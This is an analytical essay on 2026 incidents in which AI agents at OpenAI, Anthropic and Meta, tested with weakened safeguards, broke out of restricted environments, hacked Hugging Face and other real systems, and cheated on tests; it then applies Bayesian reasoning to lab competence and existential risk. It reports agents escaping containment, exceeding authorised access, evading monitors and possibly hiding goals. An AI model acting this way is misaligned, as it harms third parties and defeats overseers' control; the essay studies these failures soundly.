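OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out that its own agents were responsible. It had seen the agents communicate and reach the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. One team had observed the message board in May, but the people who handled the outage in early July did not know about it or understand its significance. They repaired the damage they could see and restarted the tests. In its report, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

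Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At the time, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model powered it or who was running it. It had already closed the security hole, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI, after its internal investigation, contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

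By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

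OpenAI had run the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also gave some agents far more reasoning capacity than its customers get, and set them tasks that might have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. When OpenAI investigated, it found that its own training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company attributed the incident as much to a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended) as to a failure of security.

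After the discovery, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and used more computing power for monitoring. The company kept adding updates to its first announcement (OpenAI 2026), and staff presented a timeline at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. But Platformer points out that no US rule required OpenAI to publish this much detail. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents.

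OpenAI also began a wider review of what its agents had been doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number does not measure how serious the incidents were.

### Incidents at other companies

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for its own. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The incidents had therefore gone undisclosed for up to about three months. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth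 incident.

Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution to these problems, and that Anthropic should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Platformer also cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

The companies had some warning that such things could happen. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment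 from an active investigation, but expected more robust ones to become much more plausible in the following months. It also found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

### Staff who left

Some of the strongest criticism has come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he left after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing put at risk shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms of these agreements became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees'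 vested shares.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote on X that his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work, so he had evidently not given up on working on safety inside an AI company.

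Anthropic has had departures too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so he too gave up money.

### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI slowed its work after the break-in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing to selected customers on 3 September.

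A second pause followed within weeks. In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, which OpenAI traced to a configuration error. The company contained the incident and suspended training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account, in which the agents found ways out through previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's configurations. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses, and that none had given the agents an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

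Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, so both pauses have ended. OpenAI did not announce the second restart until 23 October.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its staff had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of their riskier training environments for several weeks.

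Anthropic had already withheld Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, from the public in the spring, giving access only to organisations in the United States and to AISI. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.5 available to everyone that April, even though AISI's tests suggested it was nearly as capable as Mythos of carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on safeguards to make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. Altman dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Transformer thought a leak involving Mythos had cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to keep such a model secure.

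The companies have also made progress on some smaller harms. Transluce, an independent evaluation lab, tested several generations of chatbots with 690,853 simulated users in distress. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly endorsed suicide in 2 or 3% of cases, but the leading developers' current models never did. The share of conversations in which OpenAI's model encouraged a user's delusions fell from 82% with GPT-4o to about 6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.5 still reinforced delusions 36% of the time. Platformer, which reports these results, thinks lawsuits over users' suicides helped bring about the improvement.

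### The call for a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The letter warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers to anything. They asked the government to prepare a slowdown that would apply to all AI companies, rather than asking any company to slow down alone. A slowdown that applied to all of them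 would remove the competitive disadvantage that Kaplan had given as a reason for dropping Anthropic's pledge.

### Access for outsiders

Several companies have let outsiders examine systems and records that they could have kept private. For METR's study in the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors did not cover the researcher's planning and would have caught it almost immediately if they had.

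After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and reported their findings in the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

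OpenAI also limited the investigation, which covered events only up to 13 July and so left out the following six days, when the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's own account of those days is brief. The original plan was for a visit of only two days. In the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader compared the arrangement to a cover-up. Another agreed that the restrictions were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when the data it first provided was inadequate.

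Outsiders who get access to a model can't always check the final version. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI did not need AISI's approval to release the model.

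On 22 October METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

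## How much one piece of behaviour says about a company

How much one failure reveals about a company depends on how often a careful company would fail in the same way. NASA's space shuttle is an easier first example than AI because people at NASA had made numerical estimates of the risk.

### The space shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. It was the first shuttle lost. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

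If every flight carries the same risk *p*, the probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights is 25 × *p* × (1 − *p*)²⁴. For the two estimates this gives:

- engineers: 25 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴ = 0.196
- managers: 25 × 0.00001 × 0.99999²⁴ = 0.00025

The record was therefore about 790 times more probable if the engineers were right than if the managers were. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, and thought the engineers' figure was the only alternative, should then have been 89% sure of the engineers' figure.

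This calculation compares only two numbers. A risk of 1 in 25 would have made the record almost twice as probable as the engineers' estimate did, so the accident could not show that 1 in 100 was correct. (By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.)

The ratio is so large because the managers had made an extremely confident prediction, which a single accident could nearly refute. People who trust AI companies seldom say how often they would expect a careful company to lose control of its agents, so an incident is much weaker evidence against their view.

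### Three hypotheses about AI companies

Suppose the person whose existential risk estimate was 10% before the summer of 2026 had considered three hypotheses about the industry: the companies are careful and competent, they are willing to be careful but not competent, or they are not careful. The person then learns that an AI company has seriously lost control of its agents and noticed late. To find the posterior probability of each hypothesis, they multiply its prior by the probability of such an accident under that hypothesis, then divide the result by the sum of all three products, which is 0.235.

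| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the accident | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent | 60% | 10% | 0.060 | 26% |
| Willing but not competent | 25% | 40% | 0.100 | 43% |
| Not careful | 15% | 50% | 0.075 | 32% |

(The posteriors add up to 101% because of rounding.) The person started out thinking that the companies were probably careful and competent, and now thinks they probably aren't. But the person has learned little about which quality is missing, because the accident is only 1.25 times as probable if the companies are not careful as it is if they are careful but not competent.

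All these inputs are illustrative. The next table shows how the posteriors change with different ones.

| Change to the inputs | Careful and competent | Willing but not competent | Not careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 43% | 32% |
| Careful, competent companies have a 5% chance of the accident | 15% | 49% | 37% |
| They have a 20% chance | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| They have a 30% chance | 51% | 28% | 21% |
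| Priors of 90%, 6% and 4% | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Priors of 30%, 35% and 35% | 9% | 41% | 51% |

People who agree on the priors can thus reach very different estimates if they disagree about how often careful companies have such accidents. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret that AI developers had long expected an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. If so, the figure of 10% may be too low. StellaAthena, a researcher quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, takes nearly the opposite view, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic could have built a test network with no internet connection and that experts had personally warned both companies that their security was inadequate.

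These views are compatible. Perhaps nobody knows how to train a capable model so that it never tries to escape, but a company can still run the model where it can't reach any outside systems. A careful company would then often see escape attempts but rarely a break-in.

The accident and the delay in noticing it also differ in strength as evidence. Suppose the chance of losing control is 40% for careful and competent companies, 50% for willing but incompetent ones and 62.5% for careless ones, and the chance of then noticing late is 25%, 80% and 80% respectively. Multiplying these gives the original 10%, 40% and 50%. On these figures, the loss of control is weak evidence and the delay is much stronger. If the company had lost control of its agents but caught them promptly, the probability that the companies are careful and competent would have risen from 60% to 80%.

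The reasons for a delay matter too. A careful company might overlook an alert on a bad day. But Zvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes journalist Harry Booth's report that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Somebody at the company had chosen this standing arrangement or failed to question it, so it is harder to blame on bad luck.

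### Counting one failure twice

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. If someone treated this as a second accident and applied the same probabilities again, the probability that the companies are careful and competent would fall from 26% to 7%.

Treating the two break-ins as independent evidence would be a mistake, because they had a common cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents in the second break-in had not taken part in the first, but they found keys that the first group had left in a shared store of files. Once the keys were there, a second break-in was likely at any company. The update should therefore use the probability of the second break-in *given the first* under each hypothesis. If that probability is 80% for careful and competent companies and 90% for the others, the 26% probability that the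 company is careful and competent falls only to 23%.

Large numbers can be misleading in the same way. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet when they were not supposed to, and Zvi writes that this happened 141,006 times without anyone noticing. But Anthropic traced the problem to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that worked with it on the tests. The runs are therefore evidence of one mistake and a long failure to discover it. That failure still counts against Anthropic, since each run was another chance to notice.

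News coverage also repeats evidence. By September, a reader could have seen OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's technical account, OpenAI's report, the independent investigation and dozens of articles, all about the same attack. Only details that the reader did not already know or assume are new evidence. Someone who has already accounted for OpenAI noticing the attack late should not revise their estimate again each time an article mentions it.

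### More agents and more companies

A company that runs more agents will have more accidents even if it is just as careful. Anthropic's disclosure is unusually helpful because it includes the number of runs. Anthropic found three incidents, about one for every 47,000 runs. If every run carried that risk, a company with 10,000 such runs would have a 19% chance of at least one incident, and one with 100,000 would have an 88% chance. By contrast, OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs OpenAI reviewed.

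The accident rate per run is better evidence of how careful a company is, but the total number of accidents matters more to the people who might be harmed. A company that decides to run ten times as many agents has to cut the risk per run by 90% to keep the expected number of accidents the same. If it doesn't, the increase is partly the result of its decision, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as an effect of scale.

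The number of companies also matters. In the running example, 10% is the chance that at least one careful company would have such an accident. If 10%, 40% and 50% were instead the chances for each of five independent companies, the chance of at least one accident would be 41%, 92% and 97%, and the posteriors would be 40%, 37% and 23%. Someone who would have been alarmed by a failure at any of the five has to allow for the chance of failure at all five, even though the news is about only one.

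### Companies that disclose

Outsiders learn about an accident only if someone reveals it, so the update depends on the chance of an accident multiplied by the chance that outsiders hear of it. Suppose careful and competent companies would disclose 90% of such accidents, willing but incompetent ones 70%, and careless ones 30%. The chance of hearing about an accident is then 9%, 28% and 15% respectively, and the posteriors are 37%, 48% and 15%. News of the accident is still evidence against competence, but the probability that the companies are careless barely changes, because careless companies would usually have kept quiet.

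On the same figures, hearing of no accident should reassure people only slightly, because it raises the probability that companies are careful and competent from 60% to 64%.

How much to correct for this depends on how an accident became public. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it, but OpenAI did reveal whose agents were responsible. Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary. According to Zvi, the company searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents that neither it nor Irregular had known about. He advises people to react to what such disclosures reveal about the world while making sure that companies are better off for sharing more. He also thinks companies deserve no credit for disclosures they were forced to make.

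Jack Clark of Anthropic praised OpenAI for an earlier post about misbehaving models and noted that companies have many reasons not to publish such things. Zvi reports this remark in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, along with measurements that depend less on a company's candour. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. An outside tester can give the same test to several companies' models, so a company doesn't look worse merely because it was honest. However, these figures only measure how the models behaved, not whether anyone at the company was watching them.

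### From one company to the others

Feynman faced a similar question when he investigated the Challenger accident. It began in one of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and he wanted to know whether the weaknesses behind it were confined to the people responsible for the boosters or were more general, so he also examined parts that had not failed. The main engines had worked perfectly on that flight, but he found that their safety rules had deteriorated in much the same way as those for the boosters. For example, the original rule for certifying an engine required two samples to run without failure for twice as long as NASA planned to use it. NASA eventually allowed one set of turbine blades to run for a length of time at which inspectors had already seen cracks.

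Anthropic's search of its own records was such a test, and the result suggests that the problem was not confined to OpenAI. Both companies told models with weakened safeguards to practise hacking, and neither noticed for some time that the models had reached real targets. But OpenAI's agents repeatedly broke out of restricted environments, whereas Anthropic's had internet access from the start and mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

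The three hypotheses in the running example assume that all the companies are alike. Someone who is unsure of this could instead assign a 50% chance to the companies all being of one type and a 50% chance to each company's type being independent of the others'. After an accident at one company, the probabilities for another are halfway between the priors and the posteriors: about 43% careful and competent, 34% willing but not competent and 23% not careful. If the second company has a similar accident, the chance that they are all of one type rises from 50% to about 60%, so two failures are some, but not overwhelming, evidence of a common weakness.

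In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander says the more common view is that all the labs are about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to be caught first. He also quotes Fiora Starlight, who disagrees. She thinks OpenAI had already pushed hard for one result and got a badly behaved model with both GPT-4o, which flattered its users, and o3, whose training she thinks mishandled cheating. She credits Anthropic with avoiding warning shots on that scale. The cheating rates reported by the AI Security Institute partly support her comparison, but Anthropic's own incidents count against it.

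Companies with no known incidents are harder to judge. Only a highly capable model could have carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and expert assessments and hacking tests had already suggested that the leading models could do it (Barry 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*). A company with weaker models could be far less careful and still have had no such accident. Zvi ranks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the most responsible developers, and thinks worse incidents would have happened if anyone else were in the lead. This is his opinion, and there is no comparable record of incidents at other companies to test it against.

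### Conduct and incentives

Some people would rather judge AI companies by their incentives than by their individual actions. OpenAI and Anthropic did well on the White House commitments, but both depend heavily on AI for their income. Google and Meta have other large businesses, so a delayed model would cost them a smaller share of their income. On this view, a company's good behaviour so far is less informative than what it stands to gain by cutting corners later.

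In Bayes' rule, a company's incentives mainly affect the prior, since they are a reason to expect certain conduct before seeing any. Its actual conduct then changes the probabilities through the likelihoods. An estimate based on incentives alone would miss real differences, because companies competing in the same market have kept their promises to very different degrees. Conduct alone is not enough either, since a company with a good record may not yet have had much reason to misbehave.

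Incentives also help to determine how much a good action counts. Even a company with no interest in safety would publish reassuring essays or endorse a vaguely worded letter, so these actions have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Such a company would be less willing to interrupt its training. Suppose the chance that a company would pause training after a serious accident is 60% if it is careful and competent, 50% if it is willing but not competent, and 20% if it is not careful. After both the accident and the pause, the probabilities of these three possibilities would be 36%, 50% and 15%. The probability that the companies are not careful falls from 32% back to 15%, but the probability that they are careful and competent recovers only from 26% to 36%, because a willing but not competent company would pause almost as often.

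OpenAI paused some of its training, which Alexander thinks could be a big step because it cuts into the company's profits. He says he would take this back if OpenAI had needed to reorganise its computer chips anyway and was presenting the interruption as a safety measure. A pause that cost the company little would have a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

Even an action that requires a sacrifice shows only how a company behaved when the sacrifice was that large. A company that gives up two weeks of training may still refuse to give up its lead over a rival, and its standards can fall over time. Feynman found that NASA's criteria for approving launches had gradually become less strict because officials treated each successful flight as a reason to accept the same fault again. People who expect the pressure on AI companies to increase therefore have reason to give more weight to incentives, and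 less to past good behaviour, when predicting what the companies will do later.

### The dispute over Hugging Face

Commentators disagreed about what the attack on Hugging Face showed, partly because they were answering different questions. Many took it as proof that current alignment methods do not work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called this argument invalid. In a post that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he wrote that he suspected OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training at all, in which case their behaviour could not show that such training fails. He was also unsure that the training would have prevented the attack, since released models often cheat too. But he worried that people concerned about AI risk would claim too much and look foolish when more facts came out.

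Alexander thought this was a useful reminder but pointed out that it was a guess. At that stage OpenAI had said only that the test left out the filters that normally stop its models from taking part in dangerous hacking. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, likewise described the incident as a kind of upper bound, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented it. But he expected those safeguards to let some things through, as all such safeguards have so far.

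If Shlegeris was right, the incident is weaker evidence against alignment training, but it may be stronger evidence against OpenAI, because a company that gives hacking tasks to a model with no alignment training has more reason than usual to watch it closely.

Beth Barnes of METR thought OpenAI deserved credit for two practices. The first was testing models that rarely refuse requests, which is the best way to learn how dangerous a model could be. Everyone benefits from that knowledge, but the company bears the risk that the model will do harm during the test. The second was not training models to avoid incriminating statements in their written reasoning. Such training might make a model look better behaved while teaching it to hide its intentions. A company that follows both practices will have more visible misbehaviour than one that doesn't.

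Her argument is a good reason to raise the estimated probability of misbehaviour during tests at careful companies. It is a much weaker excuse for the delay, because a careful company would supervise a test more closely if it were more dangerous. Zvi considers it obviously dangerous to test a model with lowered safeguards and instructions to hack things, and criticises OpenAI for leaving such a model alone for a week.

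In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the incident should make people more worried at all. The attack came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which is a reason to worry more. But "inferior Chinese cyber-defense" seemed to have performed well and, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed, which he counted as reasons to worry less. He called the net effect indeterminate and complained that few people were paying attention to the reasons to worry less.

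Alexander replied that the second reason rested on a misunderstanding. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse records of the attack, but only after OpenAI's agents had achieved their goal. He thought the third reason was even worse, and compared it to concluding that a hurricane isn't dangerous because its first cloud brought only light rain. Before the attack, people could reasonably doubt that AI agents would hack real companies unprompted. Now that the agents have done so, one mild case adds little to the plentiful other evidence about how harmful hacking can be.

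The absence of harm is still some evidence. A harmless first case is more likely if incidents like this are usually harmless than if they are usually destructive. If those probabilities were 95% and 70%, for instance, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.4. So Cowen is right about the direction of this revision, and he never claimed that the incident was reassuring overall. But Alexander is right that the effect is small, and it is even smaller if the incidents are likely to get worse as models become more capable.

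Feynman had criticised a similar inference at NASA. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber ring that sealed a booster joint, to a depth of one-third of the ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. The engineers didn't understand why the erosion was happening, so they could not assume that it would stop at a third of the radius next time.

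Another economist, Joshua Gans, reached a different conclusion from Cowen's in *It's worse* (2026). He had been on the optimistic side of the debate, arguing that society should wait for evidence of danger before slowing AI development. After reading the independent investigation of the attack, he wrote that the evidence had arrived, much sooner than he had imagined. He was responding to how the agents had behaved, even though they had done little damage.

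Some of the later argument was about language, and people who disagreed about what the agents were could still agree about what OpenAI should have done. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular summary that described the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher, called the summary dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026) endorsed his criticism in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Yet Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed to massively improve their testing and containment.

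Mild harm would count in OpenAI's favour if the company's precautions had limited the damage, but other factors seem to explain the limited damage better. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and the company they attacked had a dedicated security team. Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* notes that a victim with fewer resources might have fared much worse. 80,000 Hours reports that most of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, for reasons nobody knows, and that Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not yet know its agents were there.

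## From company competence to the estimate of existential risk

A lower opinion of the AI companies changes an existential risk estimate by way of conditional risks. A conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if a given hypothesis about the companies is true. Suppose the person in the running example puts it at 5% if the companies are careful and competent, 20% if they are willing to be careful but not competent, and 35% if they are not careful. The overall estimate is the average of these figures, weighted by how probable the person thinks each hypothesis is. Before the accident, that was

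0.60 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.15 × 35% = 13.25%.

After the accident the conditional risks stay the same and only the weights change.

| | Careful and competent | Willing but not competent | Not careful | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk | 5% | 20% | 35% | |
| Probability before the accident | 60% | 25% | 15% | 13% |
| After one accident | 26% | 43% | 32% | 21% |
| After a second, independent accident | 7% | 48% | 45% | 26% |

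The person originally said 10% because they had never worked out what their opinion of the companies implied. The rise from 10% to 13% corrects their earlier reasoning, and only the rise from 13% to 21% is due to the accident.

The second accident adds 5 points, compared with 8 for the first, because the person has already lost most of their confidence that the companies are careful and competent. It adds this much only if it is independent of the first. For example, the later break-in at OpenAI, which agents carried out with keys left over from the attack on Hugging Face, would raise the estimate only from 21.0% to 21.4%. The same method lowers the estimate when a company behaves well. If the company pauses its training after the first accident, and the person revises the three probabilities to 36%, 50% and 15% as before, the estimate falls from 21% to 17%.

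Nobody has measured these conditional risks, and the size of the revision depends on how far apart they are. Someone who chose 10%, 12% and 14% would raise their overall estimate from 11% to only 12% after the same accident, despite losing just as much confidence in the companies.

### The 35% ceiling

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it. However badly the companies behave, the person's estimate will therefore never pass 35% as long as the conditional risks stay the same. Even after ten independent accidents it would be about 33%. (For the same reason, no amount of good behaviour could bring it below 5%.)

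Someone with these conditional risks who says 40% after the summer of 2026 must have changed them, and should say why. They may have a good reason, because the calculation includes only what the accident reveals about the companies, and the attack on Hugging Face also revealed something about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo says the attack combined kinds of behaviour that researchers had previously seen only separately. A person who had doubted that AI agents would do this could reasonably raise all three conditional risks. If they raised them to 10%, 35% and 60%, their estimate would be 37%. About 8 points of the increase would come from their lower opinion of the companies and 16 from their new view of AI.

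Reporting these two parts separately helps because a listener might accept one and reject the other. The commenter who questioned the revision in *My AI vibes are shifting* was asking for this kind of breakdown.

### Other beliefs that relied on competent companies

The person may also have relied on the companies' competence when forming other beliefs.

| Belief | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
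| A company's safety report would mention any serious danger | Less likely | Staff who overlook warnings in their own systems may overlook dangerous abilities in tests. |
| Companies can keep their models from being stolen | Less likely | OpenAI could not keep its own agents away from its stored credentials. |
| A company will find and fix the cause of a warning shot | Less likely | OpenAI repaired the damage from an outage and resumed testing, four days or less before the attack began. |
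| Voluntary commitments reduce the risk | Less likely | A company has to be able to keep its promises as well as willing to. |
| Safety work inside the companies will help | Unclear | This depends on whether the companies lack competence or care. |

The last belief could change in either direction. At a company that wants to be careful but isn't competent, a good security engineer might achieve more than at a company that already has plenty. At a careless company, managers can ignore the same engineer or give the safety team too little computing power. The accident in the running example barely helps us tell which kind of company it is, so it is a poor guide to whether someone should take such a job.

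As trust in the companies falls, it becomes relatively more valuable to have evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as an outside laboratory's test of a model or a legal requirement that inspectors can enforce.

Adding these changes to the 21% would count them twice, because the conditional risks should already include them. The 35% for careless companies, for instance, is supposed to cover the chance that someone steals a dangerous model or that the company ignores a warning. The table is more useful as a check on the conditional risks. If the person chose 20% for incompetent companies while assuming that their safety reports would be reliable, 20% was too low.

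### Warning shots as an offset

An accident that makes people trust AI companies less may also frighten governments and voters into acting. This is why Robins thinks people are now more likely to stop a dangerous AI system. People concerned about AI safety had long feared that AI would go from harmless to lethal in one jump, and he thought politicians were unlikely to act before the danger was obvious. He says the past year has disproved the idea of a single jump, because there have been alarming but survivable incidents and people are paying attention.

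The incidents show that some dangers appear gradually, but they do not disprove the idea that the last and worst one could appear suddenly. Scott Alexander finds some hope in people's habit of taking a problem seriously once it has started, but expects this to provide "a few extra chances" at most. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would understand how people react to warning shots and try not to give them any. Kokotajlo similarly worries that a less capable AI agent that understands its situation could realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to.

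The chance of a strong government response would also have to rise a lot to offset the bad news. Suppose such a response would halve the risk, and the person's conditional risks already allowed for a 10% chance of one. If the accident raises that chance to 25%, the overall estimate is 19% instead of 21%. To bring the estimate back to 13%, the chance would have to rise to about 80%. This assumes that government action helps equally however competent the companies are. It might help more if they are incompetent, because outside supervision could make up for that.

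Governments have already taken some action. Robins mentions that in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was before the attack on Hugging Face, and the administration feared that foreign adversaries would use the models for cyberattacks. The restriction is evidence that the government will intervene over misuse, and weaker evidence that it will intervene because a company can't control its own agents. The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks alarms are increasing at roughly the rate needed to scare governments into an international agreement, but has little confidence in this prediction and says politicians aren't yet taking the issue very seriously.

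A warning shot that persuades governments only in 2028 will probably come too late for this kind of agreement if two estimates are right. Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for checking such an agreement would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

### When competence hardly matters

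The conditional risks in the running example suit someone who thinks alignment is difficult but possible. Even careless companies will probably succeed if alignment is very easy, and even careful ones will probably fail if it is nearly impossible. In both cases the conditional risks are close together, so the accident hardly changes the estimate.

| Difficulty of alignment | Conditional risks | Before the accident | After the accident |
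|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1%, 2%, 3% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Difficult but possible | 5%, 20%, 35% | 13% | 21% |
| Nearly impossible | 90%, 93%, 95% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

An optimist and a pessimist can therefore both leave their estimates unchanged after the news about Hugging Face, even if those estimates differ by 90 percentage points. They also want opposite policies. Some critics in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* hold that alignment is easy and the market can handle it, so they see no reason to slow down. Nate Soares, who wants a complete halt, is quoted there as saying that pushing on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods will probably fail. He expects that even people who worked on alignment with AI's help would settle on wrong answers.

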